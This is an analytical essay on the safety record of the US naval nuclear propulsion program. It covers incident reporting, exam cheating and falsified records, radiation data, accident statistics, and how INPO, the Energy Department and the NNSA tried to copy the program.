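The Program's rules require crews and sites to report any departure from normal operation, including equipment that performs unexpectedly and errors in paperwork or training. Staff sort problems into three levels of severity, which they draw as a triangle with a reactor accident at the top.

| Level | Name | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Incident | The captain or site head writes a report that goes directly to the director |
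| Second | Near miss | Usually local managers, in a formal review, and sometimes headquarters |
| Third | Deficiency | The ship or site, although the director may choose to get involved |

If a sailor opens the wrong valve and a supervisor notices at once, everyone involved soon meets for what is called a critique, where they try to establish what happened without assigning blame. For the most serious events, senior managers hold a second meeting to work out the underlying causes and decide on lasting fixes.

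The crew then assigns the event to one or more of four causes: procedures, material, personnel or design. If a sailor was careless and the instructions were also ambiguous, for example, both personnel and procedures would be causes, and the ship would have to fix both. Someone tracks each fix until it is complete and checks whether it worked. If the event is serious enough for a formal report, headquarters engineers review the proposed fix, and other ships and sites get a copy of the report so they can avoid the same mistake. The examining board later reads the critiques of lesser events to see whether the crew is assessing its own mistakes honestly.

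The Program teaches future captains to care about small problems by having one instructor talk about megacuries of radioactivity and another about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The idea is that a crew that controls tiny amounts of radioactivity will never have to deal with huge ones.

The triangle comes from H. W. Heinrich, who argued in the mid-20th century that for every major accident there are many minor ones. A well-known problem with the theory is that minor and major accidents can have different causes. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, where managers had taken improving injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe. The Program is less likely to make this mistake, because many of its reports concern the reactor and the people operating it. A crew that often opens the wrong valves has a weakness that could contribute to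 an accident.

### What auditors found in 12,000 reports

In 1989 the chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO to investigate allegations of unsafe conditions at the Program's laboratories. GAO's staff had full access to classified records. They also wrote to more than 4,000 people working at Knolls and invited them to come forward outside working hours.

By July 1990 the Program's nine land-based reactors had generated more than 12,000 incident reports over 247 reactor-years, or about 49 per reactor per year. GAO reviewed more than 1,700 of them, including every report since the start of 1988 and all those since 1983 that Naval Reactors had rated slightly more significant than the rest.

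Most of the incident reports were about things like blown fuses, loose wires and students' mistakes. In one, a worker had entered a reactor compartment wearing his main radiation meter but not a second one. Another, which was classified, described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO found no damage to reactor fuel and concluded that the Program had reviewed the incidents thoroughly.

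GAO's nonrandom sample leaned toward the more serious reports, which makes the result more reassuring. The bigger limitation is that auditors reading incident reports can find only what somebody chose to write down. GAO's reactor review also left out ships at sea and covered training reactors on land, where contractors and field inspectors were always nearby.

GAO also found that care with radiation did not automatically carry over to other hazards. The Knolls laboratory had been reporting even blown fuses for decades. Yet for three months in 1986, Navy personnel working under its direction removed asbestos at a site in New York State while the amount in the air exceeded federal limits. A five-member board from Naval Reactors blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Knolls then wrote new asbestos rules modeled on its rules for radiation.

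### False chemistry records on the *Hampton*

On a submarine, a small group of specially trained sailors regularly tests samples of the water that cools the reactor and records the results. Impurities can damage the metal of the primary system, and unusual radioactivity can be an early sign of damaged fuel.

In 2007 other members of the *Hampton*'s squadron discovered during a routine examination that its sailors had skipped these tests and made up the records, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. The Navy first thought the crew had missed daily checks for about a month. It relieved the captain, Commander Michael Portland, of duty that October, and a spokeswoman said his oversight had failed to identify the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Commander of nuclear sub is relieved of duty after lapses* (2007).

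The Navy later reported that the crew had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006, 11 months before Portland's dismissal. Fox News reported that the Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors, some of them for cheating on officers' advancement exams, and dismissed the chief engineer. The Navy found no damage to the reactor core when the submarine returned from a seven-month deployment in the Pacific.

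The inspection system caught the *Hampton*'s crew, and the Navy punished the people in charge as well as the technicians. But finding the problem took much too long. Inspectors can spot a missing entry in the records much more easily than a plausible false one. Portland was presumably sending the director his usual letters during those months, but he couldn't have reported the false tests if he didn't know about them.

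The undamaged core offers only limited reassurance, because poor water chemistry usually causes damage slowly. The crew could skip tests for months without any visible consequence, which probably made skipping them easier.

### Stolen exams at Charleston

Before the Charleston scandal, the Navy found cheating aboard the submarine *Memphis*. Sailors had received answers by email before qualification examinations, taken tests unsupervised, and openly asked officers for answer keys, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fox News. The Navy called it a rare lapse. According to former officers in HeraldNet's *Navy dismisses nuclear-training cheating claims*, sailors on other submarines took similar, though less extreme, shortcuts. Richardson, who then commanded the submarine force, wrote about the *Memphis* in a blog post, and as director in 2014 he had to deal with the much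 bigger Charleston case.

On 2 February 2014 a sailor at the Charleston training unit told his superiors that senior enlisted operators were sharing the answers to a written qualification examination. Richardson and Greenert, the Chief of Naval Operations, heard about it the next evening and announced it at a Pentagon briefing on 4 February (Department of Defense, 2014). At first they said about 30 of the unit's 150 watch-standers were under investigation (*Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*, 2014).

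The examination was for engineering watch supervisors, the senior enlisted sailors who oversee the others running the plant during a shift. Investigators found that a file of old examinations and answers had probably gone missing between 2004 and 2006. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that sailors on one of the moored training ships then passed it around for at least seven years, partly through personal email.

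The sailors' "Pencil File" held about 600 answers. It stayed useful because the site rotated five versions of the test in a predictable order and had barely changed them since 2004, according to PBS. Headquarters keeps revising its technical specifications as it learns from failures, so it's surprising that nobody there insisted on new exam questions.

Investigators eventually implicated 78 sailors. Richardson removed 34 from the Program, and the Navy began discharging them. He cleared 32 and suspended the punishment of two minor participants who he thought could be rehabilitated. The other ten remained under criminal investigation. TribLive reported that Richardson also gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the examinations, and that investigators concluded commanders were not directly at fault.

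Richardson told the Associated Press that the reactors' safe operation had never been in question. He at first suspected that the cheating went beyond one training unit but came to believe it hadn't, according to CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests*. He thought keeping it within one unit helped the ring avoid discovery.

The reactors may well have been safe, since the people who cheated had practical experience and colleagues around them. But if they could operate a reactor safely without learning the material, the exam was testing the wrong things. If the exam did test something important, some of the supervisors training the next generation of operators were less competent than their records showed.

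The Program's inspections, audits and private letters failed to expose the cheating ring for at least seven years. A sailor reported it after reading about cheating among Air Force officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. According to the investigators, the news made him worried enough about being caught to overcome the pressure to go along with his peers. Dozens of people who had learned to report a blown fuse evidently didn't think they should report each other, or were afraid to.

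The Program rightly punishes dishonesty more harshly than honest mistakes. A sailor who pulls the wrong fuse gets more training, while one who shares exam answers can lose a career. But if nearly everyone in a unit is cheating a little, harsh punishment makes it dangerous to be the first to confess. One sailor from the *Memphis* complained that many others had gotten away with cheating, and compared losing his career to losing a driver's license for life for going five miles an hour over the limit.

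### Strain on the crews

Richardson met individually with each of the accused sailors at Charleston, where about 300 sailors served as instructors. Many told him they had seen little risk of getting caught, and many described the stress of working there. Some of the Program's best graduates become instructors as soon as they finish training and teach for two years before serving on a nuclear ship. In return for the assignment, they agree to two more years of service. They teach a difficult subject to people about their own age while still trying to pass their own qualifications.

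Former officers who spoke about the *Memphis* blamed commanders who competed to show how proficient their crews were. They said the commanders kept making the tests harder until the tests had little to do with the skills sailors needed. The Navy disputed this, but it's a plausible way for a demanding organization to go wrong. Inspectors can compare ships more easily by exam scores than by how well crews understand a reactor, so captains have an incentive to raise the scores.

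Long hours add to the pressure. For decades, submarine crews lived on an 18-hour day, with six hours on watch followed by 12 hours for maintenance, study, drills and sleep. Their bodies could not adjust to it. The submarine force began moving to a 24-hour day around 2014, which suggests it had come to see fatigue as a problem.

The Navy also pays nuclear-trained sailors some of its largest bonuses for joining and for staying. Civilian power stations want the same people, and when a sailor leaves, those who remain have to stand more watches. Lowering the Program's entry standards could ease the shortage, but it would weaken one of the main protections against mistakes.

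In 2018 the Navy moved to discipline 14 sailors from the reactor department of the aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* over the use of LSD. In 2022 three sailors assigned to another carrier, the *George Washington*, died by suicide within about a week while the ship was in a shipyard for a long refueling overhaul. None of the three was a reactor operator, but operators on the ship faced the same noise, poor housing and long delays. News reports in 2023 described mental health problems among nuclear-trained sailors. These cases don't show how common such problems are, and the Navy doesn't always announce its disciplinary decisions, as with the firings on the *South Dakota* in 2026.

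The Program's reporting system records mistakes, such as operating the wrong valve, better than it records crew exhaustion. If a tired sailor makes a mistake, the ship's command can list "personnel" as the cause, give the sailor more training and close the report without changing the watch schedule. The extra training would leave the sailor even less time to sleep.

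## What the safety record shows

As far as anyone outside the Program knows, tired crews and stolen exams have not led to a damaged reactor core. The Program's ships had accumulated more than 7,700 reactor-years by August 2025, according to a Navy text in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. They had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The fleet has added between two and three million miles a year since 2020.

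The Program collects these numbers itself, along with nearly all the figures on radiation. Outsiders have checked some of them, mostly long ago.

### Radiation doses

The people working on the ships, at the bases and in the shipyards received a combined radiation dose of 340 rem in 2025, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). That is about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. The figure excludes the laboratories and training reactors on land, which the Program covers in a separate report.

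| Year | Shipyards (rem) | Ships and bases (rem) | Total (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 18,804 | 3,529 | 22,333 |
| 1980 | 2,402 | 1,494 | 3,896 |
| 2000 | 1,009 | 727 | 1,736 |
| 2008 | 818 | 669 | 1,487 |
| 2010 | 489 | 213 | 702 |
| 2025 | 236 | 104 | 340 |

Some of this decline comes only from a change in measurement. Between 2008 and 2010 the Navy gave its ships a new type of radiation meter and began subtracting natural background radiation from the readings, and the total for ships and bases fell by two-thirds. The much larger decline before 1980 came from real improvements, such as keeping radioactive corrosion out of the cooling water and rehearsing jobs on mock-ups.

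Individual workers received their highest doses in the mid-1960s, when the shipyards were overhauling many more submarines than before. In 1966, 513 shipyard workers received more than 5 rem, which federal rules then allowed. When the Program's own 5-rem limit took effect in 1967, the number fell to one.

Between 1959 and 1967, 37 people went over the quarterly radiation limit of 3 rem. Most of them received less than 4 rem, but one received 9.7. At least one person therefore seems to have come close to the level at which the Energy Department appoints a board to investigate, which is 10 rem or more from a single event. The Program says it has never had such an event.

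Sailors and workers can also claim compensation for illnesses they blame on radiation. The Program's table lists 73 successful claims in its history, all of which the Navy considers unjustified. Since 2023 the table has omitted new claims filed with the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the Program thinks the department grants them without scientific grounds. The department granted 128 in 2025. The Navy may be right about the science, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses behind those claims were below 1 rem. But an organization that compiles its own record shouldn't omit awards because it disagrees with them, even if it discloses the omission in a footnote, as the Program does.

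Two outside reviews support the dose figures. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health judged the records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard complete. In 1991 GAO reached a similar conclusion about the Program's laboratories. No equally thorough outside review of the doses seems to have followed.

### Releases and leaks

*Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that since 1971 the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curie a year of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore. It also reports that the ships have released at most 0.4 curie a year farther out since 1973. A curie is a unit of radioactivity based on how many atoms decay each second.

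These totals exclude tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The fleet releases up to 200 curies of it a year, nearly all far from land. The Program has a reasonable case for leaving it out, because one civilian power station releases more and the oceans naturally hold about 45 million curies. But anyone who sees only the 0.002 figure will underestimate how much radioactive material the ships release.

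The best outside evidence comes from shipyards that closed. Before the Navy shut the Charleston and Mare Island yards in 1996, workers surveyed more than 5 million square feet at each one. They had to clean up about as much of the Program's radioactivity as a household smoke detector contains. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states did their own surveys and agreed with the Navy's results. Cleanup costs are higher at the laboratory sites. Houston told the Senate in 2026 that the Program had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, a significant part of it for buildings and equipment it no longer uses.

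The publicly known leaks have been small. In April 1973 the submarine *Guardfish* leaked reactor coolant while submerged in the Pacific. The crew surfaced, aired out the ship and made repairs, and several sailors went to a hospital for monitoring. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that another submarine, the *Houston*, had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during port visits in Japan. The Navy estimated the total at less than half a millionth of a curie, which is harmless. It is more worrying that the crew and its inspectors didn't find the leak sooner.

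### What zero accidents can prove

If every reactor has the same chance, λ, of an accident in any year, the chance of N reactor-years without an accident is about e^(−λN). This drops to 5 percent when λN is about 3, so a clean record makes any rate above about 3/N implausible. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound the rule of three.

By 2003 the Program had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years, which gives an upper bound on the accident rate of about 1 in 1,800 per reactor per year. For the 103 reactors the Navy then had, that is at most about one accident every 17 years. The Program now has 7,700 reactor-years and 97 reactors, so the bound is about 1 in 2,600 per reactor per year, or at most about one accident every 26 years across the fleet.

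The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of core damage at a civilian plant below about 1 in 10,000 a year. To demonstrate that rate from experience, the Navy would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take about 230 more years with a fleet of today's size. Confidence that the rate is below the bound has to come from the design of the reactors and the analysis behind it.

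The calculation also assumes that a reactor-year in 1965 is as informative about current safety as one in 2025. Since 2003 the directors have changed, and so has the contractor arrangement at the laboratories. Counting only the 2,300 reactor-years since then raises the upper bound to about 1 in 770 per reactor per year, or one accident every eight years across the fleet. The clean record is therefore stronger evidence of the Program's safety over its whole history than of its safety today.

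### The Soviet Navy, the Army and civilian power

The Soviet Navy had a similar fleet and a much worse record. K-19 went to sea without a backup cooling system, so when a pipe failed in 1961 the crew had to build one in a highly radioactive compartment. In 1965 a reactor on K-11 started up uncontrollably while workers were refueling it. Fuel in one of K-27's liquid-metal reactors overheated in 1968, and several sailors died. In 1985 another refueling mistake caused an explosion on K-431 that killed ten people.

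By rough estimates, the Soviet and Russian navies have accumulated about 6,000 reactor-years, so these four accidents amount to one per 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the US Navy would have had less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 7,700 reactor-years without an accident. The Soviet total is uncertain, and Moscow hid accidents for decades, but more complete records would probably widen the gap in accident rates.

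The US Army also ran reactors, mostly to power remote bases. On 3 January 1961, while SL-1, a small Army plant in Idaho, was shut down for maintenance, an operator lifted its central control rod much too far by hand. Power surged within milliseconds, causing a steam explosion that killed all three men on duty. The design allowed a single rod to start the reactor, and the crew had kept running it even though its control rods sometimes stuck.

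The Army's reactors ran for fewer than 100 reactor-years in total. If they had been as safe as the Navy's, the chance that the only accident in the two programs would happen to the Army was a little over 1 percent. This suggests that the Navy's reactors were safer, but people make the comparison only because the Army's SL-1 reactor exploded, which weakens the evidence.

Civilian power is a closer match. In roughly 5,000 reactor-years, fuel has melted in two US power reactors, one in Michigan in 1966 and one at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Excluding the Michigan reactor, an early experimental design, raises the chance to about 20 percent. The Navy's record is better, but luck could explain some of the difference. US civilian plants have also run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without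 another melted core.

Workers at commercial nuclear plants receive higher radiation doses than those in the naval program, averaging about 0.06 rem in 2024, according to Mueller and colleagues, compared with 0.009 rem in naval shipyards and 0.006 rem on ships and bases in 2025. But civilian reactors are much larger, and their operators have to refuel them every year or two.

### Other explanations for the difference

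Something other than safety culture could explain the Program's record. Naval reactors are smaller than civilian ones, so they give off less heat after a shutdown and are easier to cool. This probably helps a good deal, but SL-1 and the Soviet submarines had accidents even though their reactors were also small, and SL-1 was far smaller than a submarine's reactor.

Military discipline is also a weak explanation, because the Soviet Navy and the US Army had it. Discipline can even reduce safety if it leads crews to carry out bad orders or hide mistakes, as some sailors did on the *Hampton* and at Charleston.

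Money is a better explanation. The Energy Department alone budgets more than $20 million a year for each reactor, and the Navy pays for much more. The Army's program was small, and that kind of spending on its reactors would have been hard to justify. A power company has to recover its costs from customers.

The Program has also used only pressurized-water reactors since it gave up liquid-metal cooling. The Naval Sea Systems Command counts 562 reactor cores that have operated, so most of the 33 core designs were probably used many times. Each crew can learn from the mistakes of earlier crews on nearly identical reactors. The Army built only eight reactors, several of them one of a kind. But most Soviet submarines also used pressurized-water reactors, so choosing that type did not guarantee safety.

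The Navy would find it hard to hide a melted core from the public for long, because the crew would know, shipyard workers would have to deal with the contamination, and engineers in Idaho examine used cores. It could hide near misses much more easily. The Program doesn't publish its incident reports, so outsiders can't tell how often the fleet has come close to an accident.

None of these explanations is enough alone. The Program has nearly always had steady funding, a stable design and a demanding safety culture together, so its record suggests that the combination works but can't show how well the culture would work without the other two.

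### Thresher, Scorpion and SUBSAFE

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines. The Program still reports no reactor accidents because the term covers damage to a reactor, not every disaster on a nuclear ship. USS *Thresher* sank in 8,500 feet of water off New England on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. USS *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores on 22 May 1968 with 99 aboard.

Navy teams took samples around both wrecks several times, most recently in 1998. Mueller and colleagues report that no sample showed a release from the reactor fuel. The sediment did contain radioactive cobalt from the ships' cooling systems, but the cobalt's radioactivity was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural level.

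The *Thresher*'s reactor probably played a part in the sinking. The submarine was on a deep-diving test after a long period in the shipyard. Navy investigators thought the most likely cause was a failed pipe joint in the engine room, which let in seawater that damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The crew then couldn't drive the ship to the surface, and the system that forces water out of the ballast tanks also failed, probably because ice blocked its air lines. Some analysts think an electrical failure came first, without any major flooding. In both accounts, the reactor shut down as designed, and the loss of its power contributed to the sinking.

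Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. The correction was sensible, but it also shows a gap in the Program's headline figure, the count of damaged cores. A submarine can need its reactor to keep running, and the count leaves out shutdowns that put the crew in danger.

The cause of the *Scorpion*'s loss is still unknown. Investigators have suggested a torpedo accident and a battery explosion, among other causes, and nobody has found evidence that the reactor failed.

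After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, in 1963. It covers the hull, the systems that keep seawater out, and the equipment a crew needs to surface after flooding. Shipyards must keep documentary proof that each critical part is made of the right material and has passed its tests. Without that proof, the Navy will not certify the submarine to dive to its full depth.

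Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which the SUBSAFE program had not certified. Submarines improved in other ways too, but the drop is impressive, and it didn't come from Naval Reactors. SUBSAFE belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command, where ship managers, engineers and inspectors each hold part of the authority. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors both have excellent records, so a safe program evidently doesn't have to put everything under one director.

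### Two theories of accidents

The Program's record bears on an old argument about whether good management can prevent accidents in dangerous technologies indefinitely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways the operators can't foresee, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow put nuclear power plants in this group.

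In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic controllers, a power company and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, which all seemed to do dangerous work with unusually few accidents. Their high-reliability theory held that organizations can do this if they have leaders who put safety first, keep backup people and equipment, train constantly, and let the person closest to a problem deal with it.

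Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the record of US nuclear weapons, which had also never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many near misses in the files, some during the Cuban missile crisis. Backup systems had sometimes caused new failures, and military units had played down their mistakes to protect themselves. Sagan concluded that the clean record owed more to luck than it seemed to, and that Perrow's theory explained it better.

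Naval Reactors has most of the features that the Berkeley group admired, including constant training and spare equipment. But the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years can't refute Perrow's theory, because he said that accidents were inevitable without saying how often they would happen. A rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would fit both his theory and the Navy's record.

Perrow's supporters could also say that naval reactors fall outside his theory, because a self-regulating plant that gives its crew time to respond is less complex and less tightly coupled than the systems he described. If so, the design deserves much of the credit for the clean record, although it took a careful organization to insist on that design for 75 years.

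The record does rule out a more pessimistic view that any military running about 100 reactors under Cold War pressure was bound to have a serious accident within a few decades. It doesn't show whether the Program has come close to one. Near misses would be the best evidence on that, as they were for Sagan, but Mueller and colleagues explain that the Program has repeatedly widened its definition of a radiological incident to include smaller problems. This helps managers keep improving, but it makes the yearly counts useless for measuring a trend. A researcher with access to the classified reports could sort them by one fixed definition and see whether the serious incidents became rarer, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

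## What happened when other organizations copied the Program

Since 1979 the civilian power industry, the Energy Department's weapons plants, the NNSA and NASA have each tried to copy the Program after a public failure. Each took some parts and left others out, so these attempts come closer to an experiment than comparisons with the Soviet Navy or the US Army do. Those comparisons can't show how much of the Program's record came from money and good reactors and how much from its habits and organization.

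### Navy-trained operators at Three Mile Island

Power companies had been borrowing from the Program for years by hiring its former sailors. All four men in charge of the reactor when the accident at Three Mile Island began, early on 28 March 1979, had trained as operators in the nuclear Navy.

The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, while cooling water kept escaping through it.

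As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge there showed plenty of water while the core was losing it. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but within a few minutes the operators sharply reduced the flow from them. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the core eventually melted.

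Investigators concluded that the operators cut the flow because of their training. In the Navy, and again at the power company, they had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely with water, which operators call "going solid". Without a cushion of steam, a small rise in temperature can increase the pressure enough to damage the pipes. The rule made more sense on a submarine because the reactor is smaller, so a crew that wrongly held back water would have more time to notice.

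The former sailors had therefore applied a good habit to a plant it didn't suit. The Program would have required them to requalify on the new plant, with examiners who understood it. The power company's training had not taught them to recognize this kind of leak.

The industry also lacked the Program's way of sharing reports of problems. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. In the Navy, a report would have gone to the director, and other ships would have received copies.

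### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

President Carter, who had worked for Rickover as a young officer, appointed a commission to investigate. In October 1979 it urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The power companies had already begun planning a body to do this, and in December they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

INPO's first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the *Nautilus*. Zack Pate, who had also worked for Rickover, succeeded him in 1984 and stayed for 14 years. They hired many other veterans of the nuclear Navy and copied several of its practices. Teams visit each plant every year or two, watch the operators and examine the records. INPO borrows some of the inspectors from other power companies, so they know the work and can take ideas home. Its staff also study mishaps across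 the industry, share the lessons and accredit each plant's training.

The most important thing they copied was probably direct reporting to the top. INPO presents each plant's results and rating to the company's chief executive, who can't easily claim later that the bad news never reached them. The chief executives also meet once a year, and from the 1980s INPO showed them how their plants compared with other companies' plants.

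INPO left out nearly all of the director's formal power. It doesn't design or license reactors, and it can't order one to shut down. Legal authority stayed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Dozens of companies owned the plants, several manufacturers had supplied them, and few were identical, so a lesson from one didn't always apply to the next.

INPO relied on companies to pressure each other instead. Executives believed one more meltdown could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that name. Insurers also consider INPO's ratings when they set premiums.

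At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure helped force out the company's top executives. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 Pate sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and within months both its chairman and its president had left. The regulator would have struggled to remove them itself, but it took the regulator's order to stop the reactors.

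The US industry's record improved greatly between 1980 and 2000. The average reactor's output rose from about 56 percent of what it could produce to about 88 percent. The combined radiation dose to workers fell from nearly 800 rem per reactor to about 120. A typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for each year of running in 1980 and usually none by 2000.

INPO was not the only cause of these improvements. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements, owners spent billions of dollars modifying their plants, and better companies bought plants from weaker ones. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether the plants it criticized improved faster than the others. But its inspectors were looking for the kinds of problems that became rarer, and no US power reactor has melted down since the accident.

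The method can still fail, as it did at Davis-Besse in 2002. Inspectors looking for cracks found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) reports that the plant had ranked as the top performer in its region until then. Rust particles had been clogging its air coolers, but the regulator's inspectors hadn't asked why. INPO's visiting teams hadn't prevented the damage either. Davis-Besse was the plant where the same valve had stuck in 1977, so its owner had particular reason to know that a neglected warning could be serious.

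### Admiral Watkins and the weapons plants

James Watkins had commanded a nuclear submarine, worked on Rickover's staff and led the Navy as Chief of Naval Operations. When he became Secretary of Energy in March 1989, he took charge of the plants and laboratories that made nuclear weapons. Contractors ran them with considerable independence, and many sites were seriously contaminated. That June, federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made the plutonium cores of weapons, to investigate environmental crimes.

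Watkins announced that safety and the environment would come before production. He brought in other people from the nuclear Navy and sent inspection teams, nicknamed "tiger teams", to about 35 sites over the next three years, where they listed thousands of problems. He also suspended plutonium work at Rocky Flats, which never made weapon cores again. His department spent more than a billion dollars preparing to restart a reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina, but it ran only briefly in 1992.

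Watkins had copied Rickover's standards and his distrust of contractors' reports, but the department had too few headquarters engineers who knew as much as the contractors did. The plants also had no equivalent of the Program's long-settled specifications, so the department wrote new rules while the contractors were trying to follow them. He left office in January 1993, after less than four years, and the tiger teams did not outlast his tenure.

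Matthews, a member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and his co-authors looked back on this period 11 years later. They found that in the early Cold War the weapons plants had relied on expert judgment, with few regulations, and that production and safety risks were both high. After 1989 the department's oversight was frequent but disorganized, and production plummeted. Safety risks also fell, partly because practices improved and partly because the plants were doing much less. The military needed fewer new weapons by then, so Watkins was not solely responsible for the drop in either risk or production.

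The tiger teams came for a few weeks, wrote a long list of problems and left, whereas the Program keeps representatives at its sites every day. Those representatives can see whether someone has fixed a problem and whether it comes back. Matthews and colleagues also thought the department could oversee its sites better by following daily decisions than through large periodic reviews.

In the mid-1990s, at the safety board's urging, the department adopted Integrated Safety Management, a method in which workers and managers identify the hazards of each job, agree on the controls, do the work within them and learn from the result. The method lasted, but in 2004 Matthews and colleagues described its use as uneven. Two similar accidents at one site illustrate the problem. In 1994 plutonium escaped when storage cans containing flammable material caught fire. Investigators wrote recovery plans and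 requirements for safer containers, but the site had another plutonium release in 2003.

By then the department was planning to give contractors and local offices more responsibility again, with larger financial rewards for finishing on time and within budget. Most of its senior leaders in Washington stayed only about two years, so few would have remembered why their predecessors had tightened control.

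### The NNSA

Congress created the NNSA because of a security scandal. In early 1999 officials and newspapers alleged that China had obtained nuclear weapon designs from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate, and its panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, reported that June. The panel called the Energy Department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that couldn't reform itself, and cited Naval Reactors, which worked well inside the same department, as a model. It proposed moving the weapons program into a semi-autonomous agency or out of the department.

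Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency that October. The law had the NNSA's administrator report to the Secretary of Energy and barred other department officials from giving orders to the agency's staff. Clinton signed the law but objected to this separation. He told the Secretary to do the administrator's job himself for the time being and to let department officials also hold NNSA posts. The agency opened in March 2000, and its first administrator, General John Gordon, took over that summer.

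On paper, the NNSA had something like Naval Reactors' separation from the rest of the department and its direct access to the Secretary. But Congress didn't give the NNSA administrator a second post in another department or an eight-year term, as the director of Naval Reactors has. The Secretary could therefore force out an administrator without the Navy's agreement, and did so in January 2007, when Linton Brooks lost the job after another security failure at Los Alamos. Congress also couldn't legislate a staff like the one Rickover had spent decades choosing.

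GAO audited the new agency in December 2001. Conway (2002), the safety board's chairman, quoted its lessons from Naval Reactors in a letter to Bowman, the Program's director at the time. They include "focused mission, strong leadership, clear lines of authority, long-serving employees", along with strong internal controls and a culture that makes people accountable. Of these, only the lines of authority are easy to establish by statute. Conway's praise is weak evidence of the Program's safety, since he was thanking Bowman for the Program's reports about itself, and his board had no jurisdiction over it. GAO's comparison is more useful because GAO was judging an agency that had just received the legal structure and still lacked the other qualities.

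After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Brooks asked Brigadier General Ronald Haeckel to find out whether the NNSA had NASA's problems. Haeckel's team found that it did (NNSA, 2004). The agency had cut its staff, relied more on contractors, and let the program managers responsible for cost and schedule also approve exceptions to technical requirements. It had also sharply reduced its oversight of contractors and local offices before showing that the new system worked. The team called for a chief engineer with authority over safety standards and a formal process for minority opinions.

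The team explicitly left Naval Reactors out of these criticisms because it already had a recognized safety program. The two sides of the NNSA make an unusually good comparison because they have had the same parent agency, Secretary and congressional committees since 2000, so those can't explain why only one side needed the reforms. The comparison isn't perfect, because the weapons side has a more varied job, with bombs, old factories and several rival laboratories. Haeckel's team also relied mainly on its members' own experience instead of a formal inspection, but people inside the NNSA have little reason to exaggerate its faults.

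The new structure also failed to solve the security problem it was meant to solve. According to Matthews and colleagues, the NNSA had judged Los Alamos's handling of classified data satisfactory shortly before the laboratory turned out to have poor control of its classified electronic media. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.

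The NNSA also struggled with construction projects. In 2004 it expected a new uranium plant at Y-12 to cost at most $1.1 billion, but by 2010 the estimate was as high as $6.5 billion. These problems had many causes, including a shortage of people who could judge a contractor's design before construction began.

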